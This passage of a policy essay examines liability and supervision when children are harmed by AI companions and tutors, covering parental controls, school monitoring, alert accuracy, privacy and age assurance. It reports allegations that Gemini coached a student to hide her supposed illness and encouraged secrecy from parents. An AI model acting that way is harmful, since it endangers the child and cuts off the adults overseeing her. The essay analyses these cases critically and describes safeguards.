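Parents cannot edit a chatbot's replies, but they can prevent some harm by refusing to allow a companion app, keeping the laptop out of the bedroom or taking away the phone. A school can decline to set homework on an AI tutor. These measures are crude and also remove whatever was useful about the system, which affects whether a reasonable adult would take them. But because adults have these options, the second premise excuses fewer people than it seems to.

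A parent's power over a child depends heavily on the child's age. The Alaska Supreme Court compared two earlier cases from other states. In California, a nine-year-old who had been throwing rocks for more than a year hit a girl in the eye. The court let a jury decide whether his mother was liable, because she knew about the habit and her discipline had not worked. In North Carolina, a 17-year-old left home late at night and raped a woman, and the court found that his father could have done little to stop him short of guarding him 24 hours a day. Similarly, taking away a tablet will usually keep a nine-year-old from using an AI companion, but a 17-year-old can borrow a friend's phone.

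An adult can have a duty to take a precaution even if it is not certain to work, but does not deserve blame merely because a sensible precaution fails. For example, Sewell Setzer's parents took his phone, and he found it five days later.

Adults may also fail to use a control because they have never heard of it. Some philosophers hold that people deserve blame only if they believed they had an alternative, which would excuse a mother who did not know that parental controls existed. But adults can have a duty to find out about controls as well as dangers. An administrator responsible for thousands of school accounts has much more reason to study the settings than a parent with one child's phone. Even if Google gave schools no way to disable AI Mode, as some administrators complained, schools could still have warned parents.

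When a school requires a tool for homework, the school is in practice the party that can say no.

### Not seeing, not looking and being prevented from looking

The third premise is too general, because adults can fail to read a conversation for different reasons. A father who has never seen his son's messages, and had no cause for concern, has done nothing wrong. But a father who knows his son is in distress, has the password and decides not to look can hardly claim that the conversation was hidden from him. The parents in *Boston v. Athearn* faced a possible trial partly because they knew about their son's fake Facebook page and never looked at it.

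A mother whose daughter uses a school account may want to read the messages but be unable to. Whoever prevents her from reading them may then bear some of the responsibility for supervision.

English law now recognizes a duty that could apply to such a case. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) concerned a fatal crash on black ice. According to the assumed facts, Martin Kendall skidded on the ice and then tried to flag down other drivers to warn them. The police arrived, cleared the debris and left, taking their "slow" sign with them. About 20 minutes later, another driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both men. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made the road more dangerous by ending Kendall's warnings.

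In *Tindall*, the court accepted for the first time that someone can be liable if they should have foreseen that their intervention might stop another person's warning or rescue. But it dismissed the claim because the police had no reason to know that Kendall had been warning anyone. Katsampouka (2025), in *The Omissions Doctrine after Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, welcomes this "interference principle" but argues that the court did not need to discuss the creation of unreasonable risks to decide whether a duty existed. Section 327 of the American Restatement (Second) of Torts contains a similar rule about negligently preventing someone from giving aid.

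A provider whose chatbot encourages a child to keep secrets from her parents could be interfering in this sense. The company would find it hard to say, as the police could, that it did not know anyone else was trying to protect the child, since most children have parents who do. Emma's parents allege that Gemini coached her to hide her supposed illness. Their complaint about missing transcripts fits the principle less well, because a company that never offers transcripts has only failed to provide a benefit. They could argue in response that Google deliberately withholds from student accounts what it gives other users.

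### What survives of the argument

The argument fails when the danger lies outside the contents of the conversation, as it often does. A mother may know that her 12-year-old talks to an AI companion until two in the morning and has stopped seeing friends, even if she has read none of its replies. She may deserve some blame for leaving the phone in the bedroom, though not for a particular reply.

Parents and schools are therefore left with a duty about access and warning signs. They should consider whether, where and when a child of this age ought to use this system, and ask questions when the child's behavior changes or an alert arrives. They need not read every message, but once they have a specific reason to fear for the child, they have a duty to read the conversation if they can open it.

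This conclusion is about blame, and many American families could not use it to recover damages, because immunities protect parents and, as in the Cleveland case, public schools.

### The provider as cheapest cost avoider

The inability of parents and schools to supervise the messages does not by itself make the provider responsible for them, and it is possible that nobody has a duty to supervise them. Supporters of provider liability need a separate reason, and many of them give an economic one.

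The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This usually means that the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider," should pay. That party then has a financial reason to take precautions.

Under a well-known test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss. A court using this test has to estimate all three. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) instead proposed that courts should ask only which party was in the better position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to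 act on the comparison. That party would pay whether or not it had been careless.

A provider might be the cheapest cost avoider. Suppose a system for detecting distress costs $2 million a year to run for a million child accounts, or $2 per child. If parents instead spent 20 minutes every night reading their child's conversations, and their time was worth $15 an hour, supervision would cost each family about $1,800 a year. Even if the system missed many cases that a parent would catch and raised many false alarms, it could still be a much cheaper way to find the first signs of danger.

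Similar reasoning has already influenced the law of online shopping. Sharkey (2022), in *Products Liability in the Digital Age*, ties online marketplaces' liability to their superior ability to prevent harm from the products people buy there. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that market pressure does not make platforms careful enough, partly because they can profit from harmful activity that keeps users engaged. They also argue that automated monitoring has made prevention feasible. They focus mainly on platforms that other people misuse. The case against an AI provider is simpler in one way, because its own system writes one side of the conversation.

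However, a provider sees only the text. Its system can flag a despairing message within seconds at any hour, but it cannot sit with the child or notice that she has stopped eating. It may not be able to tell whether she is writing about herself or a character in a story. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) treat accidents that only one party can prevent separately from "bilateral" accidents, in which the care of both parties matters. Harm from an AI companion usually depends on the care of at least two parties, so it makes more sense to look for the cheapest avoider of each part of the problem than to choose one party for all of it. The provider might be responsible for detecting a dangerous message, for example, and the parent for staying with the child.

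Courts may also lack the information to identify the cheapest avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* discusses the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that technological change and the lack of any objective measure of social cost make such judgments an illusion. This is a serious problem with AI, because a detector that was unreliable when a child was harmed may be cheap and accurate by the time of the trial. Rizzo preferred to hold whoever caused the harm strictly liable rather than let companies escape liability, but a court would still have to decide whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

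*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) offered an alternative based on fairness. It considers the risks that the two parties impose on each other and any excuse the defendant has, not who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. A provider exposes a child to risks that the child does not impose on the provider, so this approach may also favor the child. It gives less support to a claim that the provider should have rescued a child whose distress began elsewhere.

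The law does not require a bystander to act merely because they could prevent harm. The police in *Tindall* were professional emergency responders standing beside the ice, but the UK Supreme Court held that neither fact was enough to require them to act.

39 Essex Chambers' *Case Summary* (2024) notes that English courts make an exception for a defendant with special control over the source of the danger. Unlike the police, who did not control the ice, a provider controls its chatbot, so the exception could help a child whom the chatbot itself led into danger. It would help less if a child only told the chatbot about bullying at school, and the child's family would then need another basis for a duty to intervene.

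### Parents as a moral crumple zone

Calabresi's approach can also point toward parents, since they can take away a phone with almost no expense or effort. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a reason to be careful about blaming them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

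One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe. The press nevertheless blamed human error.

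Elish found a related problem in aviation. Under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But people are bad at suddenly taking control of a system they have only been watching, which engineers call the handoff problem. Elish argues that it contributed to the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. An alert to a parent is also a handoff. If a mother wakes to a message saying only that her son may be in distress, the provider can show that its alert worked, and she appears responsible for any failure afterward.

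Elish writes about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and she does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. For example, when software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians.

The comparison with parents is also imperfect. A parent can often take a chatbot away from a child, while a pilot cannot remove the autopilot from a plane in mid-flight. A parent who understood a clear warning and ignored it would deserve blame. The child, rather than the parent, is also the person closest to the chatbot's controls. When a company responds to a death by saying that a teenager broke its terms of use, the teenager may be the one absorbing the blame.

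### The incentive not to look

If a duty depends on notice, people may prefer not to receive any. Suppose two schools issue the same laptops, but only one scans pupils' documents. At that school, a warning arrives at night and nobody reads it until morning. If the pupil is harmed, her family can show a court the recorded warning. A family at the other school would have no such record, although that school did less to supervise its pupils. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first school to cancel its scanning software.

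Providers have the same incentive when they decide whether to build a detector or employ people to review what it finds. Parents are probably less affected, since few get legal advice before checking a child's phone. However, the appeal court in *Morpheus* counted a father's monthly checks against him.

Constructive knowledge solves only part of this problem. A court can treat people as knowing what an inquiry would have revealed only if they had a reason to inquire, and a school that never scans anything may never have one.

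American courts have faced this problem before. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material it had not reviewed. Four years later a state court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher, partly because Prodigy screened what users posted. Companies that reviewed users' posts therefore faced a greater risk of liability than companies that did not. In 1996 Congress responded with Section 230, which includes protection from liability for services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

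Courts have read Section 230 as protecting even services that make little effort to remove anything. The law ended the penalty for monitoring content but gave companies no incentive to do it. Spier and Van Loo argue that Congress legislated "in the dark" about the economics and has not examined them since.

A safe harbor for child safety should therefore have conditions. It could protect a school or provider from liability for a danger its system missed if the system was reasonably accurate and trained people were reading the alerts, but it should not protect an organization whose employee read an alert and ignored it. Under this rule, a child whose case the system missed would go uncompensated. Organizations might also do the minimum and stop improving, so someone would have to update the conditions as detection gets better.

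Legislators could instead impose a minimum duty to look, which would remove the advantage of ignorance. This makes most sense for providers, because their systems already process every message. For schools, a broad duty to scan would greatly reduce pupils' privacy and might drive them to personal accounts that no adult monitors. A better minimum would require schools that do scan to ensure that alerts reach a current employee. A duty on parents to read everything would conflict with the reasoning about growing independence in *Morpheus*. The most promising combination is probably a duty on providers to look for acute danger on accounts they know belong to children, with a conditional safe harbor for reasonable mistakes.

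### When delegated supervision is meaningful

Delegated supervision is supervision that one party leaves, in whole or in part, to another person or to a technical system. A provider delegates when it offers parental controls and expects parents to use them, and parents delegate when they rely on the provider's alerts. Elish's examples show how such arrangements fail. The Therac-25 technicians could not tell anything was wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. The Air France pilots had enough information, but the system's design had left them badly prepared to use it.

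For an adult to supervise a child's use of AI in any meaningful way, five conditions have to hold:

- *Identity.* The provider knows that the user is a child and who the responsible adult is. Otherwise it cannot apply a child's settings or contact anyone.
- *Visibility.* The adult can see enough to recognize danger. For a teenager, this might mean hours of use and serious warnings, without full transcripts.
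- *Limits that hold.* The adult can restrict when and how the child uses the system, and the child cannot easily undo the restrictions. A limit that a second account defeats may be worse than none, because the adult relies on it.
- *Timing.* The adult learns of an urgent danger while there is still time to help.
- *Power to act.* The adult understands the warning, can reach the child and knows what to do next.

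According to Emma's parents, her case did not meet most of these conditions. They could not see her conversations, the school's block on the Gemini app did not keep her from AI Mode, and the warning came a month after she began the document. It did meet the last condition, because her parents could act once they knew.

No court has adopted these conditions as a legal test, but they are a way to judge whether it is fair to blame an adult for failing to supervise. A provider that gives parents a control panel that does not meet the conditions has not really handed over supervision, and should not be able to treat the parents as having been in charge.

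The conditions also depend on choosing the right adult. Some children are in danger from a parent, so alerts must be able to go to someone else, such as another relative, a school counselor or a child-protection service.

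## What parents and schools can see, and when they are alerted

Several large AI companies now give parents some information about how their teenagers use chatbots, but they rarely show parents the conversations. Schools can often see more. Many schools also run software to detect signs of self-harm, and its false alarms have sometimes hurt pupils.

### One alert from start to finish

A parent who wants ChatGPT to warn them if their teenager is in danger must first link their account to the teenager's. Either of them can send the invitation and the other has to accept it, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. If the teenager ignores the invitation, the parent gets no alerts. A teenager can link to only one adult at a time, so separated parents cannot both receive alerts.

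The boy can also remove the link whenever he likes, which stops the alerts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported this weakness when OpenAI introduced the controls, and it remains. OpenAI tells the father if his son unlinks, so he can at least ask why. One argument for this design is that a teenager may be more willing to accept a link he can end. The link covers only one account. If the boy uses another ChatGPT account or another company's chatbot, his father will get no alerts about it and may assume that nothing is wrong.

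Some weeks later the boy writes late at night that he wants to die. For his parents to be alerted, OpenAI's software has to classify the message as a sign of serious danger. It can miss an indirect remark, or a decline that shows only over many conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the school version of Google's Gemini recognized some signs of crisis in brief chats but could fail in long ones. The test covered Gemini's replies, not alerts to parents, but an alert depends on the same kind of recognition.

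Trained reviewers at OpenAI then decide whether the concern is serious enough to tell the father. They can correct mistakes, but they take time and can make mistakes of their own. Meta sets a lower threshold for alerting parents about chats with its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises that a person will review every flagged chat and that it will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will be unnecessary.

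If the reviewers agree that the boy is in danger, OpenAI contacts his father by email, text message or push notification, depending on his settings. An email sent overnight may go unread until morning. OpenAI warns that the notifications are "not real-time monitoring" and may not identify every concern.

The father must then act on very little information. The notification briefly describes the type of concern and may suggest sources of help, but it does not include what his son wrote, and OpenAI's support staff will not give him the transcript. He may not know whether the boy has a plan or a date. OpenAI advises parents to ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment and call the emergency services if the threat is immediate. This is sensible, but a frightened teenager may deny everything, as the girl in *Eisel* did.

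Few independent tests of these alerts exist. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested OpenAI's controls in October 2025, soon after their launch. He evaded them within minutes, and an alert about a simulated conversation on self-harm took about a day to reach him. BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* also describes delayed and failed notifications, but BrightCanary sells a rival monitoring app. Both tested only a handful of conversations, too few to show how common such failures are. An auditor would need to run hundreds of simulated conversations, some dangerous and some merely gloomy, and record how many led to an alert and how long each alert took.

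### What each company shows an adult

The main products differ in what they let an adult see.

| System | Conversations | Topics or contacts | Time spent | Distress alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked teen account | No | No | Not listed among the controls | Yes, after human review |
| Character.AI, weekly report to parents | No | Characters the teenager talks to most | Yes, in total and per character | Not part of the report |
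| Meta AI, supervised teen account | No | Up to 10 topics from the past week | Time in Meta's apps, not with the chatbot alone | Yes, after human review |
| Gemini, account supervised by a parent | No | No | Time in each app | None yet |
| Khanmigo, child or pupil account | Yes | Not needed | Learning activity | Yes, when moderation software flags a message |

ChatGPT's alerts cover more than suicide. Reviewers may also notify parents about behavior associated with disordered eating, and OpenAI may notify them when it deactivates a teenager's account over conversations about violence. A parent who learns from such a notice of a threat to a classmate may then have a duty to the potential victim.

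In March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, a weekly email report for parents. Parents receive it only if the teenager enters their email address. The report could show that a child spends three hours a day with one character, which may worry a parent more than any single message. Later that year, the company stopped open-ended chats for minors, so the report now covers much less. The company's bankruptcy also makes the future of the service uncertain.

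Meta's list of topics gives parents less detail than it appears to. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explained that parents could tap a topic such as Health and Wellbeing to see categories within it, including fitness and mental health. But according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a question about any one category brings up the whole list of categories for that topic. A mother therefore cannot tell whether her daughter asked about a sprained ankle or depression. A question about a friend who feels ignored by his siblings appears only as "Relationships", and very short messages may not appear at all. The list is useful mainly for starting a conversation, and Meta recommends that parents look at it with their teenager, who sees the same topics.

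Google lets parents control whether a child can use Gemini but shows them little of how the child uses it. Google says a parent must turn Gemini on for a child under 13 and then gets an email when the child first uses it. The setting that saves Gemini conversations is not available for children under 13, so a parent who checks the child's tablet may find no history to read. Parents who supervise an older child's account can see which apps the child uses and for how long. On December 1, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) announced an assistant that answers parents' questions about settings and screen time. It may help parents who find the menus confusing.

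Google also seems to be preparing distress alerts. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck, 2026) reports that an unreleased part of Google's Android app contains a notice to the child that a parent will be told about chats related to self-harm. Companies sometimes abandon features at this stage.

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the nonprofit Khan Academy, instead lets parents and teachers read a child's conversations, and it emails an adult when its moderation software flags a message. Sharing full transcripts makes more sense for a tutor than for a companion chatbot, because a pupil expects a teacher to look at her algebra and the teacher can learn from seeing where she went wrong. But a pupil may also confide in a tutor, so she needs to know before she starts that adults can read what she writes.

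### How many families link accounts

Alerts protect only the children whose families have set them up, and the available figures suggest that few have. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the U.S. Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and that about 400,000 of them (2 percent) had linked their account to a parent's. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022.

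Meta says the number of American teenagers enrolled in its supervision tools more than doubled in the year to April 2026, but it did not say how many were enrolled. No comparable figure for ChatGPT appears to be public.

Families who link accounts are probably not typical. A parent has to know that the child uses the chatbot, and Pew's survey found that many parents do not know this. The teenager also has to agree, which may be most likely when parent and teenager already talk to each other. The children who most need an alert may therefore be the least likely to have a parent linked to their account.

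### Who can read a conversation on a school account

Schools can see much of what pupils write to the Gemini app, but only if someone searches for it. Since May 2025, administrators on every edition of Google's education software have been able to search and export pupils' prompts and Gemini's replies using Google Vault, a tool for searching and preserving an organization's records (Google, 2025). Schools can set a rule that keeps conversations, so that chats remain visible in Vault even after a pupil deletes them (Google, 2026). Administrators can also find "temporary chats" in Vault, which never appear in a pupil's own history.

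Vault was built for lawsuits and investigations, not supervision. Google's *Use Vault to search Gemini app* describes it as a tool for administrators and legal staff. A counselor worried about a pupil would normally have to ask an administrator or legal staff member to run a search, and parents have no access. The school also decides how long the app keeps its history. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* gives a default of 18 months, but an administrator can shorten this to three months or turn history off.

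These documents do not necessarily contradict the allegation in *Emma Doe v. Google* that the company withholds records of student conversations from schools and parents. Google's announcements about Vault concern the Gemini app, which Emma's school had blocked. She used AI Mode, which is part of Google Search. Vault also does not cover Gemini's writing help inside Gmail and Google Docs. Schools may therefore have been able to search conversations in the Gemini app while nobody at Emma's school could read hers. No court has decided whether the school had access to her conversations.

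Google began changing how it records school searches in November 2026, the month Emma's parents sued. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes a new history that saves searches and AI-generated responses to a pupil's account. A parent who logs in as their child, as Emma's mother did, might now find earlier conversations, unless the child has deleted the history or switched it off. Administrators can stop the saving, but the document does not mention any way for them to read what is saved.

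In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect their child's education records at schools that receive federal funds. It is unsettled whether a chatbot conversation on a company's servers counts as such a record. Schools also have up to 45 days to comply, so a request may help a family work out what happened but is far too slow to protect a child in danger.

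### How school monitoring software works

Schools that want warnings usually buy them from a specialist company such as Gaggle, GoGuardian or Securly. Some products connect to the school's Google or Microsoft accounts and scan documents, emails and chat messages. Others run on the laptop or in its browser and scan searches, web pages and typed text, so they may detect what a pupil types into a chatbot, depending on the product and its settings. Software that scans only stored files will not detect this.

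*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell monitoring software to schools. Twelve advertised monitoring 24 hours a day and ten used AI to flag content, but only six described a team of people who reviewed it. A school that buys the software may therefore be scanning pupils' writing at night, while its staff are asleep.

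The monitoring contract determines what happens to an alert outside school hours. Gaggle, for example, sends urgent cases to its own reviewers, who phone the school district's chosen contacts. If none of them answers, the company may ask the police to check on the child. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed teachers for *Hidden Harms* (2022). Among those whose schools monitored pupils outside school hours, 37 percent said that those alerts went to an outside public safety body, such as the local police. A police visit can save a child in immediate danger, but it can also be terrifying. The New York Times reported in 2024 that officers had woken a 17-year-old girl over a poem she had written years earlier.

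Even accurate software can fail to alert the right person if its contact list is out of date, as the one in Emma's case allegedly was. A school could catch this fault by sending a test alert every month and checking that a current employee answers.

### The evidence on school monitoring

Researchers do not yet know whether monitoring reduces suicide. For *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), a study for the research organization RAND, Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues interviewed school staff and others with experience of the software. Staff described pupils in serious danger whom they would have missed without it. But the researchers found little evidence about how accurate the software was or whether it improved pupils' mental health. The companies that sell it publish their own counts of lives saved, which outsiders cannot check. To count a life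 as saved, a company must also assume that nobody else would have noticed the child.

On her parents' account, Emma's case is some evidence both that such software can help and that it can be slow.

False alarms are common. The Associated Press (2025) analyzed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. The records cannot show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

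Some false alarms have led to punishment. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke in a chat that her school's software was scanning. Police arrested her, and she spent a night in a cell. In an Arizona lawsuit, *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a pupil says he was at home with his mother when he typed a joke threat into a draft email about a bad grade, then deleted it. Gaggle flagged the draft and the school suspended him. In a brief supporting him, EFF (2025), a digital rights group, argued that if everything a pupil does on a school Chromebook counts as "on campus", pupils who depend on one get no break from the school's authority. Pupils whose families can afford their own computer can avoid much of the scanning.

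*Hidden Harms* reports that 44 percent of teachers at schools with monitoring knew of pupils whom the police had contacted because of it. Twenty-nine percent of LGBTQ+ pupils said that monitoring had exposed their own sexual orientation or gender identity, or that of someone they knew. These figures show that the harm extends beyond a few notorious cases, but not how many pupils were harmed, because they rely on reports by teachers and pupils, and several people may have described the same incident.

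Collecting students' sensitive writing also creates a risk of exposing it. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about monitoring in Vancouver, Washington, the school district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. In some, students had written about depression, abuse and suicide.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when few users are in danger, but human review and the number of linked accounts also affect how well an alert system works. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 linked teenagers, of whom 2,000 are in acute danger in a given month. Its detector catches 90 percent of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others:

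- True alerts: 90% × 2,000 = 1,800
- False alerts: 0.5% × 998,000 = 4,990
- Share of alerts that are right: 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 4,990) ≈ 27%

These numbers are assumptions, not measurements from any company. The result is still close to what happened in Lawrence, where officials thought roughly one-third of alerts were worth pursuing. If the false alerts went to different families each month, almost 60,000 families, or about 6 percent of those with linked accounts, would receive one within a year.

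Human review can raise the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose reviewers reject 80 percent of the false alerts but also mistakenly reject 10 percent of the true ones. Parents would then receive 1,620 true alerts and 998 false ones, so about 62 percent would be correct. But the number of endangered teenagers whose parents receive no alert would rise from 200 to 380. Meta's policy of alerting parents when the intent is unclear avoids some of those misses but produces more false alarms. That seems the better choice when a false alarm leads to an awkward talk at home, but a worse one when it brings police to the door.

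The number of linked accounts can matter more than the detector's accuracy. If those million teenagers were a tenth of the provider's teenage users, and the rest were equally likely to be in danger, 20,000 teenagers would be in danger and alerts would cover 1,800 of them. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 99 percent would cover another 180, while doubling the number of linked accounts would cover another 1,800.

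### The case against showing parents everything

Parents could learn much more from full transcripts than from alerts. Emma's and Adam's parents might have acted months earlier if they had seen the conversations. But there are good reasons not to show every parent everything their teenager writes.

Children have a right to privacy, including from their parents. In *General Comment No. 25*, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2021) interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child for the digital world. The Committee accepts that parents may monitor a child's digital activity, but says it "should be proportionate and in accordance with the child's evolving capacities". It also opposes surveillance that is routine, indiscriminate or without the child's knowledge. The guidance does not bind courts, and the United States has never ratified the Convention, but the Committee's reasoning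 resembles that of *Morpheus* on a teenager's growing independence.

Some children are in danger from the person who would read the transcript. A girl may ask a chatbot whether what her stepfather does to her is abuse, or a boy may write that he is gay when he expects his parents to throw him out. *General Comment No. 25* warns that careless monitoring can prevent a child from reaching a helpline or searching for sensitive information. Alerts pose a smaller risk of the same kind, since even a brief notice about self-harm can lead to an angry interrogation.

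Teenagers may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that a parent is reading. Schenck worries that Google's planned notice to children could discourage them from mentioning self-harm at all. No study seems to have tested this directly with chatbots, but research on health care suggests a similar effect. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop or delay using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services if their parents had to be told that they were seeking contraceptives. However, the girls were predicting their own behavior, and teenagers may respond differently with chatbots.

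Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and found that parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them. Asking questions and setting rules contributed less. The study could not prove that openness causes good behavior, since well-behaved children have less to hide, but it suggests that a parent who damages a child's trust by secretly reading transcripts could end up knowing less.

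Parents and teenagers also worry about different things. Yu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*, analyzed Reddit discussions and interviewed 13 parents and seven teenagers. The parents worried mainly about data collection, misinformation and inappropriate content, and often did not know that teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or virtual relationships. The teenagers worried more about addiction to those relationships, classmates using AI to spread harmful content, and misuse of their personal data. Without better tools, parents checked histories by hand or shared an account with their child. A parent checking a transcript for bad language could easily miss the dependence that worried the teenagers. The sample was too small to show how common these views are.

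Many parents want more detail than companies now offer. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents invented exchanges between a child and a chatbot. The parents objected to some replies that existing controls would have allowed. They wanted to see and adjust what happened in particular conversations, and to have controls suited to the child's age. The researchers did not ask the children whether they would accept this oversight.

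### Summaries and alerts as a middle course

For most teenagers, sharing time spent, a short summary and distress alerts seems a better starting point than sharing nothing or sharing full transcripts. Hours of use can show a growing dependence without exposing any messages, and they are hard to misread. ChatGPT's controls let a parent block access overnight but do not appear to show how long a teenager used it.

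Summaries are harder to get right. The topics Meta shows parents are too broad to distinguish a crisis from homework, while a detailed summary would reveal almost as much as the transcript and could be wrong. A company might do better to describe patterns, such as frequent late-night conversations about loneliness, and show the teenager the same description. The teenager could then correct mistakes and would not discover later that a parent had been watching in secret.

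An alert about acute danger should probably include more detail than OpenAI's does now. A parent told only that there is a "serious self-harm concern" cannot judge whether to wake the child or call an ambulance. The reviewers could say whether the child had mentioned a plan or a time, without sharing the rest of the conversation. This would intrude on the child's privacy, but the argument for intruding is strongest when the danger is acute.

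Parents should be able to see less as a child grows up, but none of the large general chatbots offers parental controls that work this way. OpenAI's controls, for instance, show parents the same kinds of information whether their child is 13 or 17.

OpenAI's existing Trusted Contact feature could send alerts to someone other than a parent. It lets a user name one person for the company to notify about a serious suicide concern, but only adults can use it. OpenAI could extend it to a 15-year-old who is afraid of her father, if it first checked that the person she named was a suitable adult who had agreed to be notified.

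## Limits on what an AI companion or tutor will do with a minor

Most large AI companies now restrict how their chatbots treat minors, but these restrictions protect only users the company identifies as minors. The automatic restrictions mostly affect what a chatbot writes in a single reply. Limits on hours and memory would do more to interrupt an attachment that builds over months, but a parent usually has to turn them on.

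### Age assurance

A chatbot can respond more safely to a child when it is told the child's age. KORA, a project that tests how safely AI systems treat children, ran simulated conversations with 32 models from nine companies. It tested each model twice, once normally and once after telling it that the user was a child of a particular age. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that every model scored higher with that information, by 26 points on average.

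Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, in which the child types a birth date or clicks a button. The child gives up almost no privacy, but ITIF notes that self-declaration is easy to falsify. Its error rate is hard to measure but probably high, given how many 11-year-olds use chatbots with a minimum age of 13.

A provider can also estimate age from behavior, as OpenAI has done since January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age the user gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, adds the general topics the user talks about. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for teenagers. With this method, a provider can overrule a false birth date without any effort from the family, but it has to analyze every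 user's habits, including adults'.

OpenAI's system for identifying minors at times classed about 12 percent of them as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. This is the main public figure on the system's accuracy. OpenAI had roughly 100 million underage users a week, so that rate would leave about 12 million of them without the teenage protections. The system may have improved since the report appeared in early 2026. But when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, it still had not said how accurate the system was in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

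Adults whom ChatGPT wrongly places in its teenage version have a reason to complain, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes some who did, but a 15-year-old who gets the adult version has little reason to report it. If ChatGPT wrongly identifies a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's as 18 or older, the parent's controls and alerts stop. OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent cannot restore the link unless the teenager accepts a new invitation.

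Adults who want to leave the teenage version of ChatGPT can verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes them within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an estimated age. In some places, including Italy, users must verify their age to keep using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. Identity documents are more accurate than self-declaration, but they reveal the user's identity, and some adults have none.

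Face estimates have the best public test results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a test called Challenge 25, in which software should accept only people who look at least 25. The wide margin matters because the software can easily mistake a 16-year-old for an 18-year-old. In May 2026 the best program wrongly accepted about 17 in every 1,000 underage people, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The first programs NIST tested, in 2024, wrongly accepted between 47 and 353 in every 1,000 on one set of photographs, Biometric Update reported.

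Young adults bear much of the burden of that margin. A 20-year-old who looks 20 will fail Challenge 25 and have to show a document. ITIF cites a 99.3 percent success rate with 13- to 17-year-olds for Yoti, a large age-estimation service, but that number means little without the share of adults Yoti wrongly turns away. The main photographs in the tests by NIST (2026) come from visa offices, police, immigration interviews and border posts, so software may do worse with a selfie a teenager takes in a dark bedroom.

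An age check using a selfie or document can't show who uses the account afterward. Once an adult has verified an account, OpenAI stops predicting its user's age, so a child who borrows a parent's account may get the adult version. Parents who share a computer with a child should therefore keep separate accounts.

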